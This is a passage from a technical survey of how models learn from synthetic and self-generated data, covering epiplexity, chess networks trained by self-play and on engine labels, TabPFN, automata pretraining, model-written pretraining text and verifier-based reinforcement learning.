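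Epiplexity measures how much structure data contains, not whether that structure is useful. But Finzi and colleagues found some connection with usefulness when they trained models on records of human chess games, with either the moves or the final position first. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict, so the training loss was worse, but the epiplexity was higher. After a little further training, these models did as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side had the advantage, despite their worse training loss.

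*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) goes further and trains a generator to produce data with high epiplexity for another model to learn from. Epiplexity then serves as a fitness function and could fail as other proxies do, because a generator can score highly by producing intricate patterns that are useless for anything else.

### Self-play, and whether the two accounts conflict

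Game self-play is a good test of both accounts because the rules are short and the learned skill is large. Finzi and colleagues put the rules of chess at a few hundred bytes, while AlphaZero's network, which learned only from games against itself, has tens of millions of parameters.

This loop is open by Li and colleagues' criterion, because the rules determine who won regardless of what the network predicted. But their bound is of little use for measuring what the network learned. If the rulebook takes 500 bytes, it contains at most 4,000 bits, and everything that follows from it, including the best move in every position, adds nothing to that total. Even millions of games could not give the network more than 4,000 bits of information in this sense.

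Finzi and colleagues' account explains AlphaZero better. A short program could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, but the time it needs grows exponentially with the size of the board. A network that has to answer quickly needs many patterns and rules of thumb instead, and the computation in self-play produces them. Finzi and colleagues argue this by analogy with the automata. They do not measure AlphaZero's epiplexity, and its number of parameters shows only how much the network could store.

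Networks trained by self-play store a great deal of ability. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open project that follows AlphaZero's method. Search helped choose the moves during training, but in the test the network chose each move in a single pass without search and won all five games against a human player rated above 2100.

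The two accounts mostly measure different things. Li and colleagues measure what an ideal reasoner could infer from a model, while Finzi and colleagues measure what a limited learner has to store to predict well. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines both quantities separately, one as mutual information with the environment and the other as description length under a computing limit. Computation can be enough to derive a consequence of what the model already contains, but learning a fact that nothing in the loop implies, such as the date of a battle, requires outside information.

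A model can improve in a closed loop, where it trains on its own answers with no outside signal. Suppose it answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors. The majority of 101 answers is then correct about 98% of the time, and training on the majority answer can bring the model's single answers close to that rate. This does not violate the data processing inequality, because the model's own probabilities already determined what the majority would be. Li and colleagues' claim that performance falls in such a loop is therefore too strong as a general rule. But the same procedure takes a model that is right 40% of the time down to about 2%, and nothing in the loop shows which case applies.

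### A chess network trained on an engine's verdicts

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested whether a network can store the results of search. They took 10 million chess games from Lichess, containing about 530 million positions. The engine Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position, estimating the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion labels, which would take a single copy of the engine about 24 years. They then trained transformers to predict the labels. To play, the network chooses the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without looking further ahead.

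The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans. Memorization cannot explain this, because almost every game soon reaches positions that are not in the training data. Only 1.33% of the starting positions in the test puzzles had appeared in that data.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament among programs, whose ratings are not comparable with those of human players on Lichess.

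| Player | Searches while playing | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's labels | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network alone | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the labels | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero with search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

The transformer is rated 412 points below its teacher, so it would be expected to score about 9% against it. Its weights capture much of what the teacher gains from search, but far from all of it. Performance improved with larger networks and more data, but Ruoss and colleagues do not know whether further growth would close the gap. They also note that a network trained this way is unlikely to become much better than the engine that labelled its data. Without search, Leela's network, which learned from self-play, performed better than the transformer. The comparison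 is loose because the networks differ in design and Leela's also sees the earlier moves of the game.

A network can store what search finds without storing a compressed copy of the calculation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by the Leela team, shows a position with a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break. The team's network found the only move that draws and evaluated the position as a draw. The top engines that rely on conventional search miss such ideas. Recognising a fortress replaces a very long calculation, much as recognising a moving pattern does in rule 54.

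The experiment by Ruoss and colleagues included human content. The positions came from games between people, and Stockfish's evaluation network learned from an earlier version of Stockfish built on human rules of thumb. During play, Stockfish also chose among the transformer's five best moves when both systems rated all five as almost certain to win. Without this help, the transformer sometimes made aimless moves in won positions and failed to finish the game.

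### Tables from invented causes

TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, is a cleaner case. Given a table of patients' measurements and diagnoses, for example, it predicts a new patient's diagnosis. Its developers trained the original model without any real tables. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), they used about 130 million synthetic datasets generated from random structural causal models, which are sets of equations in which some quantities influence others, with noise added.

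Each dataset has two parts. The model is given the first part with its answers, and training raises the probability it assigns to the hidden answers in the second. Because the causes differ in every dataset, memorising them doesn't help, so the model has to learn to infer a pattern from examples. When it is given a real table, its parameters stay fixed and it uses the rows as another set of examples. Its output approximates the best prediction under the assumption that real tables resemble the invented ones.

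This skill carries over to real data. *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) compares TabPFN with standard methods by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On a breast cancer dataset, TabPFN scored 0.885, against 0.852 for logistic regression and 0.830 for CatBoost, a method based on decision trees. On a dataset of breast masses from mammograms, it scored 0.934 to CatBoost's 0.843. But on a third dataset it scored 0.952, below logistic regression and XGBoost, another tree method, which both scored a perfect 1.000.

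The early versions could handle only small tables. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a version for up to 50,000 rows, five times the limit of its predecessor, and reports strong results with up to 100,000. The developers have trained the main models, up to TabPFN-3, only on synthetic data, as a comparison in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) shows. One variant, Real-TabPFN, was trained further on real tables. Other models also use the synthetic approach, including TabFM, which was trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets according to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

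TabPFN is good evidence for premise A4, that a higher score brings greater ability outside the loop, because its score is likelihood on invented data and its ability shows on real tables. But this connection depends on people having designed the causal models to imitate features of real tables, such as uneven noise and columns of mixed types. If real tables differ from the invented ones in some important way, a lower loss on the invented ones will not correct the difference. Real data can also enter when developers choose between versions of a model. *Robust Tabular Foundation Models*, for example, sets aside some real datasets for validation during training.

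### Language models that start on automata

A language model has to learn words and facts that it can't get from an automaton, so researchers have mostly used procedural data (the output of simple programs) to prepare models for training on ordinary text. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used grids of 12 by 12 cells, each with ten possible states, in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. A small neural network with random weights set the rule for each sequence, so the model had to work out a new rule from context every time. They discarded sequences that a standard compression program could shrink to half their size or less, because these were too regular.

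The models trained on 164 million tokens of this material and then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. In the main experiments, their perplexity on new text from the same sources was 4% to 6% lower than that of models without this preparation. A 6% reduction saves about 0.09 bits per token. The prepared models also learned faster. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, needed about 61 billion tokens to match the final result of an unprepared model trained on 98 billion, or 1.6 times as many.

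Ordinary text worked less well as preparation. Lee and colleagues gave one set of models 1.6 billion tokens of educational web text in the first stage, nearly ten times the amount of automata data, but the models that began with automata still had 5% lower perplexity. The researchers suggest that early training on text mostly teaches shallow regularities such as common word pairs, whereas automata offer no such shortcuts. Resetting the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, after the first stage did more damage than resetting other parts of the network. This fits the idea that the models had learned a general way of finding rules in context.

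The gains on practical tests were smaller and less even. On GSM8K, the share of school mathematics problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On BigBench-Lite, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. The improvement on HumanEval, a programming test, was not statistically significant. On that test, models first trained on a formal language of nested brackets did about as well when given many attempts, probably because code also contains many nested brackets. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) used simple algorithms as well as automata and found that the benefits for language, code and informal mathematics remained after later fine-tuning.

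The best level of automaton complexity depended on the data. Web text benefited most from the least compressible sequences and code from moderately compressible ones, roughly matching the compressibility of the text and code themselves. With ten or fifteen cell states, the benefit peaked at a moderate number of automaton tokens and then levelled off. In the largest run, automata supplied less than 0.2% of all tokens, and the model learned its entire vocabulary from text. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to do most training on synthetic data and finish with a small, carefully chosen body of text, but they have not yet tested whether automata can replace ordinary text on that scale.

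## Next-token prediction on text written by other models

Language models can supply the words and facts that automata lack, and model-written text now makes up a substantial part of the data for pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. A teacher model writes the text, and a student model trains on it, still by predicting the next token.

### How developers make the text

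The most common recipe is rephrasing. A teacher model rewrites a web page as instructed, for example as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers, and a student model trains on the result. Most of the facts come from the page, so people still supply most of the content.

Textbook-style passages require much less source text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) drew keywords at random from CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, and had Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, write chapters on those topics without source documents. This step uses hardly any human text, except indirectly through Mistral-7B's training data.

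Worked solutions start from a problem, which may come from a person, a web page or a template. *It's All Training* (2026) describes how the AI company Pleias took about 3,000 templates for mathematical problems, changed the numbers and recalculated the answers. The teacher model's memory matters less with this method because the answers are calculated.

Developers also filter the text before and after the teacher writes. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) mostly rephrased pages rated as educational by a classifier, which had been trained on ratings from another language model, Llama 3 70B. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's software for such pipelines. The software picks properties such as the intended audience at random to vary the records, has a model write each record, and rejects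 those that fail an automatic check or a model judge's assessment. People write the specification and review a small sample before the full run.

### Synthetic text alone or in a mixture

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 other kinds of text. Models trained only on rephrased pages did no better than models trained on ordinary web text, and those trained only on textbook-style passages did notably worse. Mixtures of synthetic and web text did better than either kind of synthetic text alone. When the data budget was large, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text needed only a fifth to a tenth as many tokens to reach a given loss as models trained on web text alone.

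Niklaus and colleagues instead measured the average score on 12 tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning. Their student models had 1.2 billion parameters and were trained on 21 billion tokens. In the comparison below, the teacher model, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, rewrote educational web pages in four formats. Students trained only on the original pages scored 11.82.

| Format of the rewritten pages | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half original pages |
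|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems with solutions | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question and answer | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Niklaus and colleagues conclude that training on purely synthetic data is suboptimal, because the mixture scored higher in every row and, of the formats used alone, only the mathematical one beat DCLM, a stronger web dataset that scored 13.77. Yet every purely synthetic dataset beat the pages it came from. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports a similar result for German. A teacher model rewrote 84 billion tokens of text with little educational value, and a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained only on the rewritten version matched models trained on better original text.

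The two large studies disagree about pure rephrasing partly because they measure different things. A list of questions and answers looks more like an exam than a web page does, so training on such lists prepares a model better for tests than for predicting web pages. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge this. With their best teacher model, the table format raised the score on one reading test by almost 19 points but lowered results on tests of everyday common sense.

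The best share of synthetic text varies for the same reason. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) fitted a formula to small training runs and used it to predict the best share in larger ones, accounting for the computation spent on rewriting. The largest student model had 22 billion parameters.

| Study | Measure | Best share of synthetic text |
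|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Loss on human text | About 30% |
| Niklaus and colleagues | Average of 12 tests | 60% to 80% |
| Roberts and colleagues, unlimited web text | Loss on varied human text | Under 10% in the smallest runs, 32% in the largest |
| Roberts and colleagues, unlimited web text | Loss on correct answers in mathematics and code | 100% at moderate budgets and above |
| Roberts and colleagues, only 5 billion tokens of web text | Loss on varied human text | From 13% to 71% as computation grew eightfold |

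The teacher's training data explains the figure of 100%. The teacher, SmolLM2, had been trained on large collections of mathematics and code, and the students' web text contained much less of both. The pages SmolLM2 rewrote therefore carried over skills that the original pages lacked. In the largest runs, replacing all the web text with rewritten pages cut the loss on code from 1.04 to 0.53 bits per byte.

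### A corpus with no web pages

Pleias went furthest in removing ordinary text. Its corpus, SYNTH, consists of almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers that two teacher models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles totaling about 80 million tokens. A stronger model supplied examples for training those teachers. The corpus is less purely synthetic than its name suggests, because the articles supply nearly all the facts and some exercises include retrieved passages for the student model to cite.

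A student model with 594 million parameters was trained on 158 billion tokens of this material, about two passes through the corpus. It scored 0.7 points below Qwen3-0.6B on open-ended tasks and 4.7 points below it on multiple-choice tests. Qwen3-0.6B is a model of similar size from Alibaba, trained on about 36 trillion tokens. Pleias also trained two models of the same design with the same amount of computation, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. Neither could answer multiple-choice questions at first, so both received brief extra training in answering them. They still scored 16 to 17 points below the SYNTH model on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points below it on open-ended tasks.

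Niklaus and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with SYNTH scoring 10.03 and educational web pages 11.82. Both results may be sound. They stopped training at 21 billion tokens and tested how well models continue a text, whereas Pleias trained for seven times as long and tested its models with questions, the format of most of SYNTH. An extra 100 million tokens of training may not make up for 158 billion tokens of practice at answering. It is therefore unsettled whether SYNTH is a good general corpus, but the models trained on it show that a small model can become fairly capable without a web crawl.

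### Faster learning and a higher final level

For a student of fixed size, researchers often describe the loss after D tokens by

L(D) = E + B / D^β,

where E is the level that the loss approaches with unlimited data. Better text can lower B, which speeds up learning, or lower E, which improves the final result. These are easy to confuse. If β is 0.3, halving B lets the student reach the same loss with 2^(1/0.3), or about ten, times fewer tokens, but E stays where it was.

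Measuring speed in tokens also leaves out the compute used to write them. Roberts and colleagues count six operations per student parameter for each training token, plus four per teacher parameter for each token the teacher rewrites. If a teacher with 7 billion parameters rewrites a third of the text for a student with 1 billion, the average token takes about 2.6 times as much compute as ordinary web text. The five- to tenfold speedup that Kang and colleagues found then shrinks to roughly two- to fourfold, unless other students reuse the text.

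*BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025), from the data curation company DatologyAI, makes the largest claim about speed. It reports that a student with 8 billion parameters needed only 23 billion tokens of the company's mixture, 40% of it synthetic, to match the result of training on 180 billion tokens of lightly filtered web text. The synthetic text was based on carefully selected pages, so some of the gain came from the selection. A smaller experiment in the same study separates the effect of rephrasing from that of selection. Students with 1 billion parameters averaged 45.5% on 14 tests after training on 10 billion tokens of good web text twice, 46.2% after training on 20 billion different tokens once, and 49.2% after training on the same 10 billion tokens once and a rephrased version of them once.

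The evidence about the final level, E, is weaker. Kang and colleagues estimate that E is lowest for a mixture with one third rephrased text, but this is an extrapolation far beyond their largest run. They also project that, with 50 billion tokens, larger students trained only on rephrased text would do worse than those trained on web text.

Roberts and colleagues tested the level more directly by limiting the human text to 5 billion tokens. The students' loss on new text rose when they read the human text more than about three times. The researchers then trained a teacher of the same size as the student on the human text and had it rewrite that text. The teacher learned to rewrite from a stronger model's versions of 1,000 documents, which could pass on little outside knowledge. At all four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, students that read a mixture of the human and rewritten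 text reached a lower loss than students that read only the human text, however many times it was repeated. The rewriting could add few facts, so it must have helped the students learn more from the facts already in the text. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, pursue the same aim by training a model on the relations between documents in a corpus and using it to write new ones.

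Paraphrased text may stop helping once the student is large enough. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) treats each repeated or paraphrased token as a fraction η of a fresh one. If η is 0.2, 10 billion fresh tokens and 30 billion paraphrased ones are worth 16 billion fresh ones. In that study η falls as students grow, and its formula implies that paraphrasing stops helping beyond 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues dispute this because their 22-billion-parameter student still gained, with a loss of 0.983 bits per byte against 1.061 for web text alone. Those losses are averages over 16 sources, however, and a third of the improvement came from computer code, which the teacher had learned well and the web text did not cover. On Wikipedia the loss fell by only 0.01. The run shows that a large student can still gain knowledge from its teacher, but it is weak evidence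 about paraphrases that add no knowledge.

Adding more synthetic mathematical text may also eventually stop helping. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) generated training material from web documents on mathematics, and Roberts and colleagues report that its benefits levelled off at about 300 billion tokens.

### Students that exceed their teachers

Microsoft reported that phi-4, a December 2024 model trained largely on synthetic text, surpassed its teacher, GPT-4o, on science and mathematics questions. According to Kang and colleagues, the phi-4 team argued that synthetic text is especially good for reasoning once web text yields diminishing returns, but conceded that it can leave a model with weaker factual knowledge. Phi-4 was also trained on web text and went through later stages of training, so its results don't isolate the effect of the synthetic text.

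The 22-billion-parameter student had a lower loss than its teacher on 10 of the 16 sources, using about a tenth of the teacher's training computation. But the teacher had 1.7 billion parameters, and on six of those ten sources a student trained without rewritten text also beat the teacher. On the other four, the 22-billion-parameter student's lead was less than 0.01 bits per byte. The teacher's performance evidently did not limit the student's, though the student's size explains much of the result.

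Comparisons between models of equal size are more informative. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters answered more questions correctly after training on rephrased text from a teacher of their own size. In *Polyglot Teachers* (2026), however, students with up to 27 billion parameters trained on 25,000 multilingual examples generated by Gemma 3 27B, and all performed worse than it did.

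A student model can surpass its sources if their errors average out. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict moves in records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They proved that sampling at a low temperature can make this possible. Sampling at temperature τ replaces each probability p with one proportional to p^(1/τ). Suppose the players choose the best move in a position 40% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over ten others, at 6% each. At τ = 0.5, the model chooses the best move 82% of the time. If most players make the same mistake, a low temperature makes that mistake more frequent.

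Next-token training on the games teaches the model only to reproduce the players' mixture of good and bad moves. The improvement comes from how the model is sampled afterwards, so a student can learn it only from text that a teacher sampled in this way. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this effect skill denoising. They distinguish it from skill selection, in which a model follows whichever source is good at the task, and from skill generalization, in which it combines what different sources know.

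A student can also outperform its teacher's unaided answers if the teacher had extra information or computation when it produced the training data. Pleias's teachers were given the relevant Wikipedia passage when they wrote their answers, and the student learned to give such answers without it. The student can therefore answer questions that its teacher could not have answered without the passage. Likewise, a student that learns the results of a teacher's long reasoning, as the chess network learned the results of Stockfish's search, can exceed the teacher's quick answers, which is easier than exceeding its best work.

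Selection is the third cause. *ChartVerse* (2026) describes a student that outperformed its teacher at reasoning about charts after the developers anchored the answers to known facts and chose problems by how often models failed them. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), imitating a teacher that scored 23.9 on a test of using unfamiliar documents raised a student's score from 13.7 to 22.8. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 24.6, above the teacher's score. *Ask to Distill* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to writing questions, and its student scored about 35% on a programming test, slightly above the teacher's 33.7%.

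A stronger teacher does not reliably produce a stronger student. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, the best teacher scored 27.0 but produced the weakest student, which scored 19.7. Maini and colleagues compared four teachers for rephrasing, and the one with the lowest test scores produced the best training text. Kang and colleagues found no benefit from using a teacher with 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, and Niklaus and colleagues found little or no benefit beyond 1 billion. Rephrasing a page takes little knowledge because the page supplies it. Solving a problem takes more, and a larger teacher did help with chart reasoning, where 100,000 of its examples helped the student more than 600,000 from the smaller teacher.

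### Narrower knowledge and more uniform writing

Pleias asked its largest model, with 13 billion parameters, to describe subjects from the articles behind SYNTH, and 82% of the claims that could be checked against Wikipedia were correct. For 600 subjects outside those articles, the model declined to answer 67% of the time, and only 62% of the claims it did make were correct. OLMoE, a comparable model trained on far more web text, declined only 7% of the time, and 81% of its claims were correct.

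The high rate of refusal results from SYNTH's design. For one fifth of the questions about its source articles, the right response is to refuse, correct the question or express doubt. *It's All Training* explains that otherwise the student would see only questions with confident answers and would learn to answer everything. Web text already contains expressions of doubt, but the designers of a synthetic corpus have to plan for such habits, and the corpus will lack any they overlook.

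A teacher model's outputs can also be repetitive. Niklaus and colleagues prompted two teachers of equal size for 1,000 mathematical problems each. Qwen 3 followed the format every time, but 115 of its outputs began with identical introductory text. SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68% of the time, but its most common opening appeared just three times. Checking outputs one at a time would have favoured Qwen 3, yet across the four formats its students averaged 14.49, compared with 16.55 for SmolLM2's. Variety may not fully explain the difference, because SmolLM2's own training had included rewriting.

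Using several teachers reduces the problem, though it preserves much less variety than human text does. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on answers to the same set of questions, written either by a Llama model, by several different models or by people. The model-written answers were about three times as long as people's and used a more limited vocabulary. To see how far each student's writing had changed, they measured the perplexity of its answers under the original model, which is lower when text is more predictable. For Llama 8B, perplexity was 1.30 before fine-tuning, 1.26 after training on one teacher's answers, 1.38 with several teachers and 2.68 with human answers. Students of several teachers also predicted human text better than students of one.

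Fine-tuning on either human or synthetic answers could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. But models fine-tuned on synthetic answers kept more of their writing quality, which makes their harmful answers more useful.

### The loss depends on who wrote the text

Before any fine-tuning, Llama 8B had a median perplexity of 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on answers from other models of similar size, and 7.04 on human answers. In bits per token, these are losses of about 0.4, 1.4 and 2.8. Replacing human text with the model's own would therefore cut the loss to a seventh without the model learning anything. Repeated data also distorts comparisons of training loss. *It's All Training* notes that its Wikipedia model reached a low training loss by making about 17 passes over the same articles.

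Kang et al. and Roberts et al. avoided these distortions by measuring loss on fixed collections of mostly human text outside the training data. Even then, the best share of synthetic text was 32% for predicting varied human writing and 100% for mathematics and code, so choosing a share requires deciding which loss matters.

Many of the gains in these experiments appear on tests that the training did not optimise. They support premise A4, that a higher score brings greater ability outside the loop, but only for well-chosen text. Next-token prediction rewards a student equally for predicting a worked proof and for predicting the same introduction 115 times. Some text was better because of the knowledge in its sources, the computation used to write it, and the selection that removed the worst of it, all of which came before the student's training began.

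## Selecting outputs by a rule that can be checked

Some selectors apply an exact rule, such as the rules of a game, and need no human judgement. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, and a test suite runs a program and compares its results with the expected ones.

### One round of training

Each round starts with a batch of problems. The model writes several answers to each, often 8 or 16, with enough randomness that they differ. The checker gives each answer y to problem x a reward r(x,y) of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Li and colleagues write out the two kinds of update described earlier.

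Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains only on the answers that pass. If q is their distribution, the parameters θ move along

E_{y∼q} [ ∇log p_θ(y|x) ].

The policy gradient, a basic method of reinforcement learning, keeps every answer and weights it by its result:

E_{y∼p_θ} [ (r(x,y) − b(x)) · ∇log p_θ(y|x) ].

The baseline b(x) is usually the average reward for that problem.

With unlimited samples, policy gradient and rejection sampling take their first step on any one problem in the same direction, the one that raises the success rate fastest. The baseline term in the policy gradient averages to zero, for the same reason that a model learns nothing from its own unselected output. This leaves ∇Z(x), where Z(x) is the share of the model's answers that pass. The rejection-sampling update is ∇Z(x)/Z(x), which differs only in size. In practice the two methods differ more, because samples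 are few and rejection sampling often takes many steps on the same kept answers.

GRPO, a popular version of the policy gradient, also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of answers. If two of eight answers pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a weight of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the group has no effect, so the model can learn directly only from problems it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

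### How good the checker has to be

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) measured the value of checking on a task with known answers, predicting the eigenvalues of 5-by-5 matrices. A transformer trained on 200,000 examples was right 20.2% of the time, counting an answer as correct if it was within 1%. When it produced 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was right for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it rated most probable was right for only 19.2%, so the model's own probabilities did not help to find the correct answers.

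This generator then labelled up to 10 million new matrices, and Feng and colleagues trained new models on the results. Without a checker, a model trained on 10 million examples still performed worse than the generator, which had learned from 200,000. Accuracy nearly doubled when a perfect checker selected the examples.

They also tried checkers that accepted every correct answer but let a wrong one through with probability p_noise. Their theory rates such a checker by

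p* = 1 / (1 + p_noise).

The formula comes from a simpler task with two possible labels. If the generator is wrong with probability p, correct examples make up 1 − p of its output, and all pass. Wrong examples that pass make up p · p_noise. Most of the examples that pass are therefore correct as long as p is below p*. With unlimited data, the student learns the majority label, so its accuracy drops from 100% to 0% as p rises past p*.

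In the eigenvalue experiment, the student matched its generator at a p* of about 0.65, which corresponds to a checker that accepts about 54% of wrong answers. Since only a fifth of the generator's answers were correct, about two thirds of the accepted examples were still wrong. The theory taken literally would require a stricter checker, with a p* of about 0.80, the generator's error rate. One likely reason is that wrong eigenvalues vary a great deal, so the student can learn the correct ones even when they are a minority.

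A checker this lax works only because its mistakes are random. When Feng and colleagues moved from matrices to news summaries, they found that a stronger model is not always a better checker. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than the generator, Llama 2, but using Llama 3 to select Llama 2's summaries worked about as well as selecting at random. Selecting the summaries closest to human-written ones worked much better. A student trained on the top eighth by this measure outperformed one trained on the full set of human summaries, though this method needs a human summary of every article.

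### AlphaZero

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero only the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v. A search uses both to explore possible continuations and returns better move probabilities, π. The program plays both sides with the help of this search until the game ends, and the rules give the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then lowers

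(z − v)² − π · log p + c · ‖θ‖².

The first term improves the forecast. The second trains the network to predict the moves the search favored, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. The third keeps the parameters small.

Selection alone would stop improving the model once every output passed, as in the earlier example that stalled at 81%. AlphaZero avoids this because its search can find better moves than the network proposes, so the network always has better moves to learn from. It also plays against itself, which keeps the games evenly matched. An earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, used strict hill-climbing, replacing its best network only when a new one won 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continually.

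AlphaZero became stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training in which 5,000 specialised processors generated games. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. In shogi, it beat the champion program Elmo by 90 wins to 8. In Go, it won 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. During training it discovered the twelve most common human chess openings without having seen any of them.

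### Geometry and formal proofs

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh et al., 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, another Google DeepMind system that started without human text. A program draws random figures, and a deduction engine works out what follows from them by fixed rules. Tracing each conclusion back to its premises yields a theorem with a proof. The researchers trained a language model from scratch on about 100 million of these. Given a new problem, the model suggests extra points and lines, and the engine tries to complete the proof. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, against 10 for the best earlier program and an average of about 26 for human gold medallists.

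*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean, a formal language with an automatic proof checker. Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof started from a language model pretrained on code and mathematical text. Its problems also came from people. Another model translated about a million of them into some 80 million Lean statements, often producing many versions of the same problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted.

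AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind (2024) announced this as the first silver-medal-level result by an AI. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest. Nature Asia reports that AlphaProof's developers still saw limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

### A model that sets its own exercises

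*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write and solve its own problems. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to obtain the output. The same model then has to supply a missing piece by predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, or writing the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Python checks the answer.

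The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct solution. For writing a problem, it receives one minus its own success rate on that problem, or 0 if it always succeeds or always fails. If it solves a problem once in eight attempts, for example, it receives 0.875 for writing it. The researchers supplied only one example at the start, a program that returns its input unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Coder. Its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on three programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics tests. The average of the two scores after training was 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best rival model, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems. The gain increased with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

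The "zero" in the name refers only to the data added at this stage, because Qwen's models had already learned from vast amounts of human text and code. Some of the gain may come from making that knowledge easier to use. The general version of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 27.5 to 38.4 in mathematics with this method, but Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 37.0.

| System | Starting network | Source of the problems | Checker |
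|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Random weights | Its own games | Rules of the game |
| AlphaGeometry | Random weights | Randomly drawn figures | Deduction engine |
| AlphaProof | Pretrained on code and mathematical text | Human problems, translated by a model | Lean |
| Absolute Zero | Pretrained on human text and code | The model itself | Python |

### New ability, or old ability made reliable?

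When training starts from a language model, it is hard to tell whether it adds ability or makes existing ability more reliable. Researchers usually approach the question through pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 1%. Its average pass@1 is 15.5% and its average pass@256 is 96%. If training raises the first success rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 45% because the model solves the first problem more reliably, but average pass@256 falls to 50% because it can no longer solve the second.

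*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models (the same models before this training) overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The base models also assigned high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, and that its ability stays within the base model's limits. Training on a stronger model's solutions did extend those limits.

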